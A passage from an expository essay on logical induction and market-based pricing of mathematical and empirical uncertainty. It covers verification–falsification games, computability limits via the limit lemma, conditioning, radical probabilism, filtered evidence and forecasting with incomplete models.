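Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that no cleverer rule works for sentences with at least four alternating quantifiers. Suppose a program could turn every such sentence into a stream of daily payouts that tends to $1 exactly when the sentence is true. Like the claim about heads, "the payouts tend to $1" has three quantifiers, so the program would have removed one. Repeating this step would reduce any sentence of arithmetic to three quantifiers. Truth in arithmetic would then be definable within arithmetic, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

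If payouts must also tend to $0 when the sentence is false, fewer quantifiers are enough to rule out a payout rule, and no rule works for all two-quantifier sentences. The proof uses Joseph Shoenfield's *limit lemma*, which concerns programs that guess whether each item belongs to a set and may change each guess finitely often. Such a program can end up right about every item exactly when the set can be defined in both two-quantifier forms, Σ₂ and Π₂. Rounding a working rule's payouts to the nearest dollar would give guesses of this kind about which Σ₂ sentences are true, but the set of true Σ₂ sentences can't be defined in both forms. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) uses the same lemma to determine which questions a statistician can eventually answer from random samples.

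An adversary who colours the grid while the market examines it shows why. As long as the payout is 50 cents or less, the adversary extends one black row. If the payout stayed there forever, that row would be entirely black and the payout should have approached a dollar. Once the payout rises above 50 cents, the adversary puts a white square in that row and in every new one. If the payout stayed above 50 cents, there would be no black row and the payout would again be wrong. When it falls back, the adversary starts a new black row. The payout must therefore either settle on the wrong side of 50 cents or keep crossing it forever. The adversary can be a program that simulates the market's rule, so the grid can be defined in arithmetic.

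The two results are compatible because they have different requirements for false sentences. The market can handle the grid if the payout on a false sentence doesn't have to settle. It tracks the first row where no white square has turned up yet, and pays a dollar every day except when a white square turns up in that row. If a black row exists, the payout is eventually a dollar every day. If none exists, the payout keeps returning to zero, so the seller of a false sentence never gets a final settlement.

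### Letting the buyer and seller choose

AIhub's *Practical complexity of optimal play in games for two* (2022) describes a game in which Alice picks a number and Bob tries to pick a larger one. Bob always wins by adding 1. His method amounts to a proof that for every number there is a larger one.

The *verification–falsification game* extends this to any sentence of arithmetic. The holder of a share names a number for each "there is", and the issuer, who sold the share, names one for each "for every". They move in the order the quantifiers appear, and each knows the earlier moves. When no quantifiers are left, a program checks the remaining claim. The dollar goes to the holder if the claim is true and to the issuer if it is false.

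Suppose Ben bets 90 cents that for every *m* there is a prime *n* larger than *m*, and Clara bets 10 cents against him. Clara names 20, Ben names 23, and a program confirms that 23 is a prime larger than 20, so Ben wins the dollar. He could have won whatever number *m* Clara named by using what is essentially Euclid's argument. He would multiply all the numbers from 1 to *m*, add 1, and name a prime factor of the result. None of the numbers from 2 to *m* divides the result, so that factor must be larger than *m*.

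The game also gives the right answer for the sentence on which the windows failed. If Ben buys "some *x* is at least as large as every *y*", he has to move first. He may name 1,000, but Clara then names 1,001, which she couldn't have done in a window of 1,000 numbers.

Players may name several numbers at once. If Ben has learned that either 5 or 8 has some property, but not which, he can name both and win if either is correct.

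### A theorem about constructive truth

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence *constructively true* if some program, playing as the holder, beats every program that plays as the issuer. They call it *constructively false* if some program, playing as the issuer, beats every program that plays as the holder. Their main theorem is that the price of every constructively true sentence tends to $1 and that of every constructively false sentence tends to $0.

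Each agent in their market has a budget, a program that trades and a program that plays. Ann matches people who buy a sentence with people who buy its negation. If the sentence costs 60 cents, its negation costs 40, and each pair of buyers together stakes a dollar. She sets the price so that the two demands are equal. Unlike in the original market, each order depends only on the price of its own sentence, so Ann can search for one price at a time and doesn't need Brouwer's theorem.

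The proof resembles the one for the logical inductor. Ann plays the buyers' programs against each other, so she wins exactly as many games as she loses, and the agents as a group can't make money from her. No agent can lose more than its budget, and the budgets have a finite total, so no single agent can win without limit. If the price of a constructively true sentence kept falling below 95 cents, an agent with a winning program could buy a share each time, win the game and gain at least 5 cents. Its winnings would then have no limit, which is a contradiction.

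This last step assumes that the games end. The rules let an agent pass while its program works out a move, and a program that never finds a move can pass forever. Suppose Ben buys "some row is entirely black" and names a row that really is black. Clara must now name a white square in that row. There isn't one, but her program can keep looking forever, in which case Ben never gets his dollar.

A better proof can't fix the theorem, because every Σ₂ or Π₂ sentence is constructively true or constructively false. If the grid has a black row, a very short program wins for the holder by naming that row. If the grid has no black row, a program wins for the issuer by searching whatever row the holder names until it reaches a white square. The theorem would therefore give every two-quantifier sentence the right price in the limit, but by the limit lemma, no program can compute such prices.

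Sawin and Demski's 2013 result supports the same conclusion. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), it shows that fairly coherent prices that approach $1 for every true Π₁ sentence must end up very low for some true Π₂ sentences. Under the theorem, true sentences of both kinds would end at $1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh posted their paper in January 2024, and its record lists no revised version.

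Setting a deadline for each move would force the games to end, and the argument about the 95-cent price then seems to work, but prices would come to reflect which side has a winning strategy among programs that meet the deadline, which need not be the true side. In a grid without a black row, Ben could name a row whose first white square is too far away for Clara to find in time.

In a related example, a stronger player wins with a false sentence. The example comes from Soloviev's *The Verifier-Falsifier Games with Restrictions on Computational Complexity of Strategies* (2022), which set out to study players with limited computing power, and the logician Thierry Coquand explains it in *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic* (2026). It uses the Ackermann function, *f*, which grows faster than any function the issuer can compute. The holder defends the false claim that there is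 an *x* such that every *y* is at most *f*(*x*). He starts with *x* = 0 and moves to the next number whenever the issuer finds a *y* larger than *f*(*x*). Eventually the issuer's *y* is too small, and the holder wins.

### True sentences that no program can defend

A sentence with three quantifiers can be true without being constructively true. One example is "for every program there is a number *s* such that, if the program ever halts, it halts within *s* steps". This is true because *s* can be the number of steps the program takes to halt, or any number if it never halts.

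Clara names a program, Ben names a step *s*, and Clara then tries to name a later step at which the program halts. If Ben had a program that always output a large enough *s*, he could test whether any given program halts by running it for *s* steps. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Ben has no winning strategy that a program can follow. Clara has no winning strategy either, because for every program she might name, some value of *s* defeats her, and a simple program could output that value for Ben.

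The theorem gives no limit price for sentences like this. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that the price must settle somewhere, for the same reason as in the original market. They don't know where, and the limit might depend on the order in which agents join the market. They also have no results about how good the prices are before they settle, for example that a bet on an uncalculated digit of π would be priced at 10 cents.

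Ben can defend the sentence if he is allowed to change his answer. He first names 0. If Clara shows that her program halts at step 5,000, he changes his answer to 5,000, and she can no longer refute him. Guillermo and Miquey (2014), in *Classical realizability and arithmetical formulæ*, also use the halting problem to show that a program may need such *backtracking* to defend a true sentence. *Learning, Realizability and Games in Classical Arithmetic* (2010) describes a general method in which the player records what the opponent's replies have revealed and returns to an earlier move when that record grows.

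Coquand gives the example of a function *f* with *f*(0) = 10, *f*(1) = 8 and *f*(2) = 3. Ben claims that *f* has a smallest value and names 0 as the input that gives it. Clara replies with 1, where the value is lower, so Ben switches to 1, and after her next reply he switches to 2. The values are whole numbers and can't fall forever, so Ben must eventually win. But he may win without finding the smallest value. If *f*(4) is 0 and Clara doesn't notice, the game stops with Ben at 2, where the value is 3.

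Backtracking makes the game fit classical logic, in which a proof that a number exists need not identify it. In this version, a formal proof gives a strategy that a program can follow. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore suggest measuring the strength of a mathematical theory by how much money an agent could earn by trading and playing only according to the theory.

### Money that may have to go back

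Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh first considered letting both players revise their moves indefinitely, with the payout changing to match the current state of the game. Clara could then no longer gain by stalling, because once Ben named a row, he would have the dollar until she found a white square in it.

But Ben never knows whether he will get to keep the dollar. If the grid has no black row, he can name a new row each time Clara refutes the old one, and his share might be worth $1, $0, $1, $1 and $0 on successive days. He may have spent the dollar by the time he has to return it. The market uses budgets to give successful agents more influence, but Ben's wealth doesn't show how successful he is if it keeps changing this way. If he had to keep the whole dollar in reserve, he could never use his winnings, even when he was right.

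Having each player choose only once avoids this problem but brings back the games that never end. The limit lemma implies that no computable rule can make payouts settle correctly for every two-quantifier sentence.

The other difficulty they raise is the cost of finding a strategy. A share pays only if the holder can win, so its price depends partly on how hard it is to win. Suppose Ben is certain that a sentence is true, but finding the right number will take 30 cents' worth of computing. He won't pay more than 70 cents for the share, and a reader who takes the price as a probability will think he has doubts. The costs may also differ between the two sides, since finding a black row can be much harder than finding a white square in a given row.

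Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a separate market for playing programs. If a program that can win costs 30 cents, adding this to the share's 70-cent price gives Ben's true confidence. The market might also help an automated market maker that trades on its own account, which would otherwise need its own way to play every sentence it bought.

They accept that the price of a bet should partly reflect how hard it is to find winning moves. On their constructivist view, the probability of "there is an *x* such that for every *y* …" is the chance that people will find an *x* that works for every *y* they can find. This is close to the intuitionist's bets on proof, but Ben can win without proving anything, through a lucky guess or because Clara plays badly.

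### Depending on a fixed theory

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that the logical inductor takes a formal theory as its source of truth. They think a full account of logical uncertainty should also explain why anyone should trust logic, ideally by showing that traders who use it make money.

The original market depends heavily on its theory. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for instance, that if an efficient program lists programs that all halt, Ann learns to expect that each one will halt, long before it does. She also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. Both results rely on her own theory eventually proving each case.

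If the theory is wrong, Ann's prices will be wrong too. Suppose her theory is Peano's axioms plus the false claim that those axioms lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this theory is still consistent. Ann would price the false claim at a dollar, and no trader could exploit her, because the claim is true in every world she considers. In the game, anyone who bought the claim would have to derive a contradiction from Peano's axioms, which is impossible.

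The objection that Ann ignores quantifiers is only partly fair. Some of her worlds make "some number has this property" true while making it false of every particular number. But the deductive process also lists theorems about quantifiers, such as "if 3 has this property, some number has it", and her prices become consistent with them. Her prices still can't meet the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues showed that no program's coherent prices over arithmetic can, even in the limit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that their own limit prices can't meet it either, and suggest a weaker kind of probability that they have yet to define.

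With a fixed theory, Ann can also reward work that goes unrewarded in the game. A mathematician might prove that some row of the grid is black without learning which row, or even how far down to look. The mathematician's share would be worth a dollar in Ann's original market, but in the game she would have no row to name.

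## Pricing observations and mathematics in one market

Suppose a machine tosses a coin marked 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and nobody sees how it lands. The machine also computes a distant digit of π and records 1 if the digit is odd and 0 if it is even. Its screen then shows the XOR of the two numbers, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Anyone betting on the screen before it lights up is uncertain about both the coin, which has to be observed, and the digit, which has to be calculated.

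Ann prices "the coin is 1" at 70 cents because the coin is bent. She prices "the digit is odd" at 80 cents because a quick method that is right four times in five gave an odd digit. If she treats the two claims as independent, she can multiply their probabilities and price "both are true" at 56 cents.

| Coin | Digit | Probability | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | Even | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1 |
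| 0 | Odd | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1 |
| 0 | Even | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 |

The screen shows 1 in the two middle lines, so the claim that it shows 1 should cost 38 cents. If Ann sees that the coin is 1, only the first two lines remain, and the price becomes 0.14/0.70, or 20 cents. If she instead finishes the calculation and finds that the digit is odd, the first and third lines remain, and the price becomes 0.24/0.80, or 30 cents.

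Independence matters because prices of 70 and 80 cents for the two parts allow "the coin is 1 and the digit is odd" to cost anything from 50 to 70 cents. The corresponding price for the screen can be anywhere from 50 cents down to 10. A market that covers both kinds of uncertainty therefore has to price the combinations as well as the parts.

### Listing what the camera shows

Ann's original market needs only a new symbol in its language for each observation, one that the axioms of arithmetic don't mention. The symbol b₁ stands for "the first toss is 1", b₂ for "the second toss is 1" and so on. A camera records the tosses, and each day the deductive process lists that day's result along with the new proofs.

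A deductive process is computable by definition, so some program must be able to produce the whole stream of observations. A lamp that flashes on a fixed schedule meets this condition, but an endless series of real coin tosses almost certainly doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out random axioms for this reason. They say that adding one random bit to the market each day could give a logical inductor a source of randomness, but they leave the construction for later work.

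The existence proof doesn't seem to need the restriction. On day *n* Ann uses only what the list contains by then, so she could take the entries from a camera as they arrive, and still no polynomial-time trader would exploit her. The proofs about what she learns are less secure without the restriction. Many of them use a trader who waits for one share to pay before she buys the next, and who checks whether it has paid by recomputing the list herself. No program can recompute a camera's record of random tosses, so traders would have to receive the record as an input, and someone would have to check the proofs again. Sentences about Ann's own future prices are a further difficulty, because arithmetic can describe her program but not the camera's future input.

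In the published algorithm, the list affects prices through the traders' allowances, so the price of a listed observation doesn't jump to a dollar the same day. Suppose Ben and Clara each have an allowance of $1, and Ben buys one share in "the coin is 1" from Clara for 70 cents. Until the result is listed, Ben could end up with as little as 30 cents, so he can risk no more than that on the digit. If the list then shows that the coin is 1, he has $1.30 and Clara has 70 cents. Ben's later orders therefore count for more than Clara's. Traders can also now buy "the coin is 1" below a dollar without risk, and their buying pushes its price up.

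### Bets that are off if the condition fails

Ann can also leave the list alone and calculate *conditional prices*. The price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. "The screen shows 1 and the coin is 1" costs 14 cents and "the coin is 1" costs 70 cents, so the price of "the screen shows 1" given "the coin is 1" is 20 cents.

On an early day, dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B may give nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that by day 17 Ann hasn't yet learned how "and" works for a certain pair of sentences. She prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, so the conditional probability of A given B comes out at 1,200 per cent. They therefore cap the result at 1. The cap doesn't correct results that are too low. Ann prices "B and B" separately from B, and if she prices it lower, the probability of B given B is less than 1, when it should be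 exactly 1.

Nevertheless, the conditional prices, taken over all days, provably form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom. A pair of trades makes this plausible. Ann's customer buys one share of "the screen shows 1 and the coin is 1" and sells a fifth of a share of "the coin is 1", each for 14 cents.

| Coin | Screen | The customer's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | –$0.20 |
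| 0 | Either | $0 |

This is the same as buying a share in the screen for 20 cents, with the bet cancelled if the coin is 0. Any trade at the conditional prices can be matched in this way by one at the ordinary prices, so a trader who could exploit the conditional prices could also exploit the ordinary ones, and nobody can. To size her orders, though, she has to divide by the price of B, and the market's rules allow only a form of division in which the divisor can't approach zero, so the argument needs some assurance that the price of B won't approach zero.

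### Why prices stay off the floor

It comes from *non-dogmatism*, the rule that a limit price is zero only if the axioms refute the sentence. To see why Ann obeys this rule, suppose the price of B sinks towards zero although the axioms don't refute B. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25, a third below 12.5 and so on. She spends less than a dollar in total but keeps accumulating shares without limit. Since no proof refutes B, there is always an open world in which all her shares pay. She would exploit Ann, so the price can't sink to zero. Similarly, it can't rise to $1 unless the axioms prove B.

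Garrabrant and colleagues also give a floor for a sentence's limit price that depends on the sentence's complexity. If the shortest program that writes the sentence has *k* bits, the limit price is at least C/2ᵏ, where C is the same positive constant for all sentences. A sentence that needs ten more bits may have a floor about a thousand times lower.

None of this prevents Ann from pricing everything at zero on a particular day, and she can still recover later. A strict Bayesian can't recover, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. The traditional advice to Bayesians is therefore to assign 0 only to logical falsehoods and 1 only to logical truths.

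An infinite list of observations or axioms, such as the axioms of set theory, needs a stronger result. If Ann priced each axiom at 50 cents and treated them as independent, the first ten together would cost about a tenth of a cent, and the price would fall toward zero as more were added. The theorem of *uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out in the limit. For any consistent list of sentences that a program can write out, the limit price of the first *n* joined by "and" stays above some fixed positive amount, however large *n* is.

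Ann can therefore condition on a growing list of sentences, using the first *n* on day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that she still has a logical inductor as long as an efficient program can write the list. So a market that starts with no mathematical axioms becomes a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic when Ann conditions on Peano's axioms one by one, as if she were observing them.

This theorem doesn't cover random tosses either. After twenty tosses of a fair coin, the exact record should cost about one ten-thousandth of a cent, and each further toss halves that price. Ann can condition on any finite record, but the theorem gives no guarantee for an endless random record. So for endless observations, conditioning requires a stream that is efficiently computable, while listing requires only a computable one.

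### The same observation, two sets of prices

Suppose Ann runs one market in which she lists an observation and another in which she conditions on it. Both are logical inductors for the same enlarged theory, so they end up agreeing about everything the theory settles. They may still disagree on any given day, and they may disagree forever about what the theory leaves open, such as a toss the camera will miss.

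Conditioning changes every price at once, but dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If B costs 2 cents, a one-cent error in the price of "A and B" changes the conditional price by 50 cents. Listing avoids the division, but prices then move only as traders respond. Listing also takes money from traders who were wrong about the observation, whereas conditioning leaves them with the same money and so the same influence on the prices that Ann divides.

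### Predicting what comes next

In the setup so far, the symbols b₁, b₂ and so on give Ann no information until the camera reports. Her limit prices for them are still good predictions by the standard of Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

Solomonoff's method runs a general-purpose computer on a program of random bits. The *universal semimeasure* of a string such as 01101, written M(01101), is the chance that the computer's output begins with that string. A particular program of *k* bits turns up with probability 1/2ᵏ, so strings with short programs get more weight. M is called a "semi"-measure because some programs stop printing, so the chances of 011010 and 011011 may add up to less than the chance of 01101. No program can calculate M exactly, but a program can approach it from below by running more programs for longer.

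Let P∞(01101) be Ann's limit price for the sentence "b₁ is false, b₂ is true, b₃ is true, b₄ is false and b₅ is true". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that

P∞(σ) > C × M(σ)

for every finite string σ. Mathematicians say that P∞ *dominates* M.

This limits Ann's mistakes. Suppose a 100-bit program prints exactly what the camera will show. Then the record's weight under M is at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ however long it grows, so its limit price never falls below C/2¹⁰⁰. That price is the product of the conditional prices of the successive observations, each given the ones before. Each time the true next observation has a conditional price of 50 cents or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times, plus a number that depends on C. After that, the true next observation always has a conditional limit price above 50 cents, though Ann's daily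 prices may take a long time to come close to the limit prices.

M doesn't dominate P∞ in return. If the bits stand for the sentences of arithmetic in some fixed order, Ann's limit prices give positive weight to the sequences that agree with Peano's axioms, whereas M gives them none. If M gave them any, a computer running a program of random bits would have some chance of printing consistent answers to every question in arithmetic, and logicians have proved that this chance is zero. So conditioning Solomonoff's predictor on more axioms each day can't produce sensible beliefs about arithmetic, because the weights in the denominator shrink to zero.

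### Whether the digit is just another observation

In some ways the market already treats the coin and the digit alike. Before she looks at the coin, Ann sees a 70 per cent chance that the screen's price will fall to 20 cents and a 30 per cent chance that it will rise to 80, which averages to today's price of 38 cents. Before she calculates the digit, she sees an 80 per cent chance of a price of 30 cents and a 20 per cent chance of 70, which also averages 38. If looking and calculating take the same effort, she should look, because her best guess about the screen will be wrong 20 per cent of the time once she knows the coin, compared with 30 per cent once she knows the digit.

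Observations and mathematics differ, however. If the camera breaks, the deductive process still reaches the digit eventually, so the price of "the digit is odd" goes to $1 and the screen's price settles at the price of "the coin is 0", perhaps 30 cents. Non-dogmatism keeps the coin's price away from both $0 and $1 forever. A faster computer can also give a trader an advantage over Ann on the digit, but not on the coin.

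Learning from an observation also differs from learning from a proof when Ann supposes something false. After conditioning on seeing the coin land 1, she can still use her old prices to price what the screen would have shown if it had landed 0, which gives 80 cents. But once a proof shows that the digit is odd, the price of "the digit is even" approaches zero. The price of the claim about the screen given an even digit then becomes a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero, and no theorem guarantees that this ratio is sensible.

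So it seems right to put mathematical and empirical sentences in one market and let any trader bet on either, contrary to the suggestion that traders handle logical uncertainty and the market maker handles empirical uncertainty. The two kinds of sentence differ in what can settle them.

### Changing one's mind without an observation

Bayes' theorem covers the case in which Ann becomes certain of some proposition E. Her new price for A is then her old price for A given E. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey doubted that people often become certain of anything. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light may come away 80 per cent sure that it is red, but be unable to name any fact she is certain of that would justify the 80 per cent.

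Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. If a glimpse makes Ann's confidence in E equal to *c*, her new probability for A is

*c* × P(A given E) + (1 − *c*) × P(A given not-E).

If she glimpses the coin and becomes 90 per cent sure that it is 1, the screen's price moves to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26 cents.

Under this rule the order of the glimpses matters. Suppose Ann next glimpses the screen and becomes 60 per cent sure that it shows 1. She ends up 80 per cent sure of the coin and 60 per cent sure of the screen. If she had glimpsed the screen first and the coin second, reaching the same 60 and 90 per cent, she would have ended up 90 per cent sure of the coin and 43 per cent sure of the screen. Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to describe a glimpse by how much it multiplies the odds, which gives the same result in any order. The glimpse of the coin multiplied the odds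 by nearly four, from 7:3 to 9:1.

Jeffrey's broader view, *radical probabilism*, drops the rule. Ann may change her probabilities without conditioning on any proposition, as long as the changes don't give a bookmaker a way to profit. Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, worked out a formal version. Abram Demski thinks logical uncertainty motivates the view much better than dim light does. Ann's price for the digit may change overnight just because she has thought for longer. In her market, the new prices come from a search for prices that balance the traders' orders. Someone could always invent evidence that would have led a Bayesian from the old prices to the new ones, but only after learning the new prices.

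There is a well-known Dutch book argument against such freedom. Suppose Ann prices the screen at 20 cents given that the coin is 1, but a bookmaker knows that she will price it at 40 cents after seeing the coin land 1. He can then profit however the coin lands. He buys a share in the screen from her at 20 cents, with the bet off if the coin is 0, and sells her a tenth of a share in "the coin is 1" for 7 cents. If the coin is 0, he keeps the 7 cents. If it is 1, he sells the screen share back to her for 40 cents and pays her 10 cents on the coin, so he gains 17 cents.

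Demski answers that the bookmaker has to know in advance how Ann will change her mind. If her price might move to 40 cents or to 5, he doesn't know whether to buy or sell. When Ann can predict her own change of mind, the argument is sound, and Demski accepts that she should then follow Bayes. He also thinks she should follow it on average. If she expects to see the coin tomorrow, the price she expects for the screen, supposing the coin is 1, should be 20 cents. By then she may have calculated the digit, so the actual price may be nothing or a dollar. But she gives those prices an 80 and a 20 per cent chance, so the average is still 20 cents.

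Radical probabilism also requires beliefs to settle over time, which conditioning doesn't guarantee. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and gives each an even chance, but the coin is fair. Whenever heads and tails are level, her probability for each hypothesis is back at 50 per cent, and the next toss moves one to 67 and the other to 33. A fair coin returns to level infinitely often, so her probabilities never settle. Ann's prices can't behave this way, because they have to settle.

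### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer much of this. Ann may be unsure how the coin landed after a glimpse, but she can be sure that her camera sent a particular signal, and she can condition on that if she knows how often the camera errs. She can treat calculations the same way. She observed that her quick method gave an odd digit, and she based her price of 80 cents on that observation. The fair coin caused trouble because her list of hypotheses didn't include "the coin is fair". If she adds it, her probabilities settle.

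Demski replies that the longer list will always miss some sequence, such as 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads and so on. He adds that no reasoner can have a correct hypothesis about everything it meets. If two players of rock-paper-scissors could each predict the other perfectly, each could also choose a move the other hadn't predicted.

A Bayesian can do well without the true hypothesis on her list, as long as the list has a best one. For rock-paper-scissors, that may be "the other player moves at random". Solomonoff's predictor loses only a limited amount compared with any computable predictor, even if no program generates its data.

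This reply is strong where observations arrive one after another and only the next one matters, but weaker for mathematics. To condition on "my quick method gave an odd digit", Ann needs to know how likely that result was if the digit is odd and how likely it was if the digit is even. She would need such probabilities in advance for every calculation she might ever make. Radical probabilism doesn't supply them either. It identifies which patterns of change are faulty but not where good changes come from, and Demski concedes that he has no practical methods of his own. Logical induction does specify where the changes come from, but it requires more computing time than anyone has.

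### Evidence with money behind it

The deductive process has a special position in Ann's market because it determines which worlds remain possible. Demski has suggested replacing it with an ordinary trader who has unlimited money and buys every proved sentence that costs less than a dollar. A camera could do the same for observations. He uses the word *judgement* for anything that can serve both as a prediction, which may gain or lose money as prices later change, and as evidence, which moves prices now.

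The advantage is that evidence can then come in degrees. Ben and Clara together wanted 3 − 5*p* shares of φ at price *p*, so Ann charged 60 cents. Suppose a third trader arrives with evidence about φ.

| The new trader | Shares wanted at price *p* | New price |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who is 90 per cent sure and has little money | 5 × (0.9 − *p*) | $0.75 |
| An equally sure witness with more money | 45 × (0.9 − *p*) | $0.87 |
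| A camera that is certain | 45 × (1 − *p*) | $0.96 |
| A certain camera with much more money | 495 × (1 − *p*) | $0.996 |

Evidence can therefore be weak because its target price is below one dollar or because little money backs it. Conditioning on a fact is the strongest case, with a target of one dollar and unlimited money.

Giving a trader unlimited money is unsafe if she reverses her trades. If she buys φ up to a dollar and then sells it down to nothing, other traders can profit by selling to her at the top and buying from her at the bottom, as often as she repeats this. The deductive process can safely have unlimited money because it never reverses its trades. Demski thinks a trader whose only trades keep the prices of simple sentences at 5 cents or more would also be safe, but not alongside the deductive process, which may refute one of those sentences and push its price to zero. He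 hasn't yet defined in general which traders are safe.

Someone outside the market must also decide who should get the unlimited money. This choice is easy for arithmetic. Demski would also like to use the scheme for philosophy, with intuitions as traders of moderate wealth, and for training AI systems on questions where the available answers are no more reliable than the arguments. One objection is that philosophy has no list of proofs to correct the starting intuitions, so two people who start with different intuitions might settle on different answers, with no trader able to exploit either.

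### True reports, selected by someone else

Prices can differ greatly depending on whether the market lists "the stamp is blue" or "the seller told me that the stamp is blue". *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer selling a box that may contain a diamond. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave out other things he knows.

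Suppose there are ten independent marks, each of which looks favourable on 60 per cent of boxes with diamonds and 30 per cent of empty ones. If Ann starts at 50 per cent, picks a mark herself and finds it favourable, she should raise her probability to 67 per cent. If the seller has looked at all ten and shows her a favourable one, she should raise it only to about 51 per cent. His evidence tells her almost nothing, because he could have shown her a favourable mark for 99.99 per cent of the diamond boxes and 97 per cent of the empty ones. This is the standard Bayesian treatment, which takes into account the seller's decision to show her the mark as well as the mark itself.

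Mathematicians can select their reports too. Clara is a Bayesian who gives an unproved conjecture A an even chance. A speaker knows that B is a theorem, but Clara hasn't seen the proof and gives B an even chance, independently of A. Telling her B wouldn't change her opinion of A, but he tells her only that A implies B, which is also true. That rules out one of four equally likely cases, and A holds in one of the remaining three, so her probability for A drops to 33 per cent. He then takes another such theorem, C, and tells her that *not*-A implies C, which brings her back to 50 per cent. He can keep moving her opinion with true statements like these for as long as he has theorems to which she gives roughly even odds.

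Clara could defend herself as Ann did with the seller, by asking why the speaker chose those statements, but this takes a model of the speaker, which is hard to have even in principle. Suppose that a program computes Clara's probabilities, that they respect "and", "or" and "not", and that she is sure the speaker never lies. Suppose she also gives any positive probability to the speaker being someone who will recite all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in a certain order. If he starts to do so, she will eventually be more than 90 per cent sure that he is that person. She must then be more than 90 per cent sure of every theorem, since he is going to say it, and less than 10 per cent sure of every sentence that the axioms refute, since he is going to say its negation. Her probabilities would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. So Clara has to give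 such a speaker zero probability from the start, even though he only recites theorems.

Ann avoids this problem because her daily prices needn't be exactly consistent with "and", "or" and "not". Her price for A must also settle, whatever order the proofs arrive in. A speaker who controls the deductive process therefore can't make it swing back and forth forever, though he may still mislead her for a long time.

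Demski argued that thinking about filtered evidence is very hard, but said that he lacked a practical case in which Bayes' rule fails. The post *the impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* offers one, in which a reader faces two camps of news sources and doesn't know how reliable either is. If each camp confirms its own reports and disputes the other's, the reports may fit either camp being the honest one equally well. Commenters objected that readers can check some reports against court rulings, scientific papers and government records, and that facts often become clearer with time. One asked for a mathematical definition of the network of sources and a proof of the impossibility.

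In Ann's market, each report that someone can check is a share that pays, and it moves money towards traders who trusted the right camp. This helps only with facts that somebody reports, and a newspaper can leave a fact out forever. In arithmetic, the deductive process eventually reaches every theorem, so a biased order can only delay when Ann sees it.

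## Forecasting random events from partial models

Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) adapts the market method to records like a camera's endless record of random tosses, which the theorems about Ann's original market don't cover. Its forecaster starts with a list of possible rules. If the observations fit one of them, the forecasts come to agree with that rule, even if it leaves most of what happens undetermined.

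### Hypotheses that leave things open

Suppose Ann watches a screen that shows an endless row of bits, numbered from 0, and every odd-numbered bit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. The even-numbered bits may come from coin tosses, a hard calculation or someone trying to fool her. She should still learn to predict the odd-numbered bits from the ones before them. Kosoy credits the problem to a 2009 list of open questions by Marcus Hutter.

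An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution over whole sequences, so it includes probabilities for the even-numbered bits, which Ann may know nothing about. An *incomplete model* is a set of distributions. The model for the copying rule contains every distribution under which each odd-numbered bit is certain to match the one before it. A set with one member is an ordinary hypothesis.

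Kosoy's other example is a noisy sensor with three possible readings. Thirty per cent of the time, it shows a reading chosen uniformly at random, regardless of its surroundings, so each reading always has at least a 10 per cent chance. The model contains every distribution that meets this condition, whatever process produces the readings the other 70 per cent of the time.

The set must be *convex*, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. If Ann tosses a coin to choose between two distributions that obey the copying rule, the resulting mixture obeys it too. The set described by "the chance of heads is either one third or two thirds" is not convex, because an even mixture of the two gives heads a chance of one half on the next toss. Ann can still put the two possibilities on her list as separate models.

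Forecasting methods usually come with one of two kinds of guarantee. One kind assumes that the true distribution is among the forecaster's hypotheses. This is often unrealistic because the forecaster needs more computing power than any of those hypotheses, so the world would have to be simpler than the forecaster. The other kind assumes nothing about the world but usually covers only short-term forecasts. Kosoy assumes that the true distribution belongs to one of the forecaster's incomplete models. An adversary may choose the distribution from within that model, and may even respond to the forecasts.

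### Correcting mistakes one bit at a time

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a simpler precursor of the method, which forecasts only the next bit. The forecasts are made in a game with three players. Skeptic announces how many shares in "the next bit is 1" he will buy at each price *p*. His order S(*p*) must be continuous, like those in Ann's market. Forecaster then chooses the price, and Reality reveals the bit *y*. Skeptic gains S(*p*) × (*y* − *p*).

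Forecaster sets the price by the rule that Ann used for Ben and Clara, so Skeptic can't gain, whatever Reality does.

How useful the forecasts are depends on what Skeptic tests. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a test of whether the average forecast matches the proportion of 1s. A forecaster can pass by always predicting the previous bit, because after *T* rounds the average forecast differs from the proportion of 1s by at most 1/*T*. But if the bits alternate, every forecast after the first is wrong.

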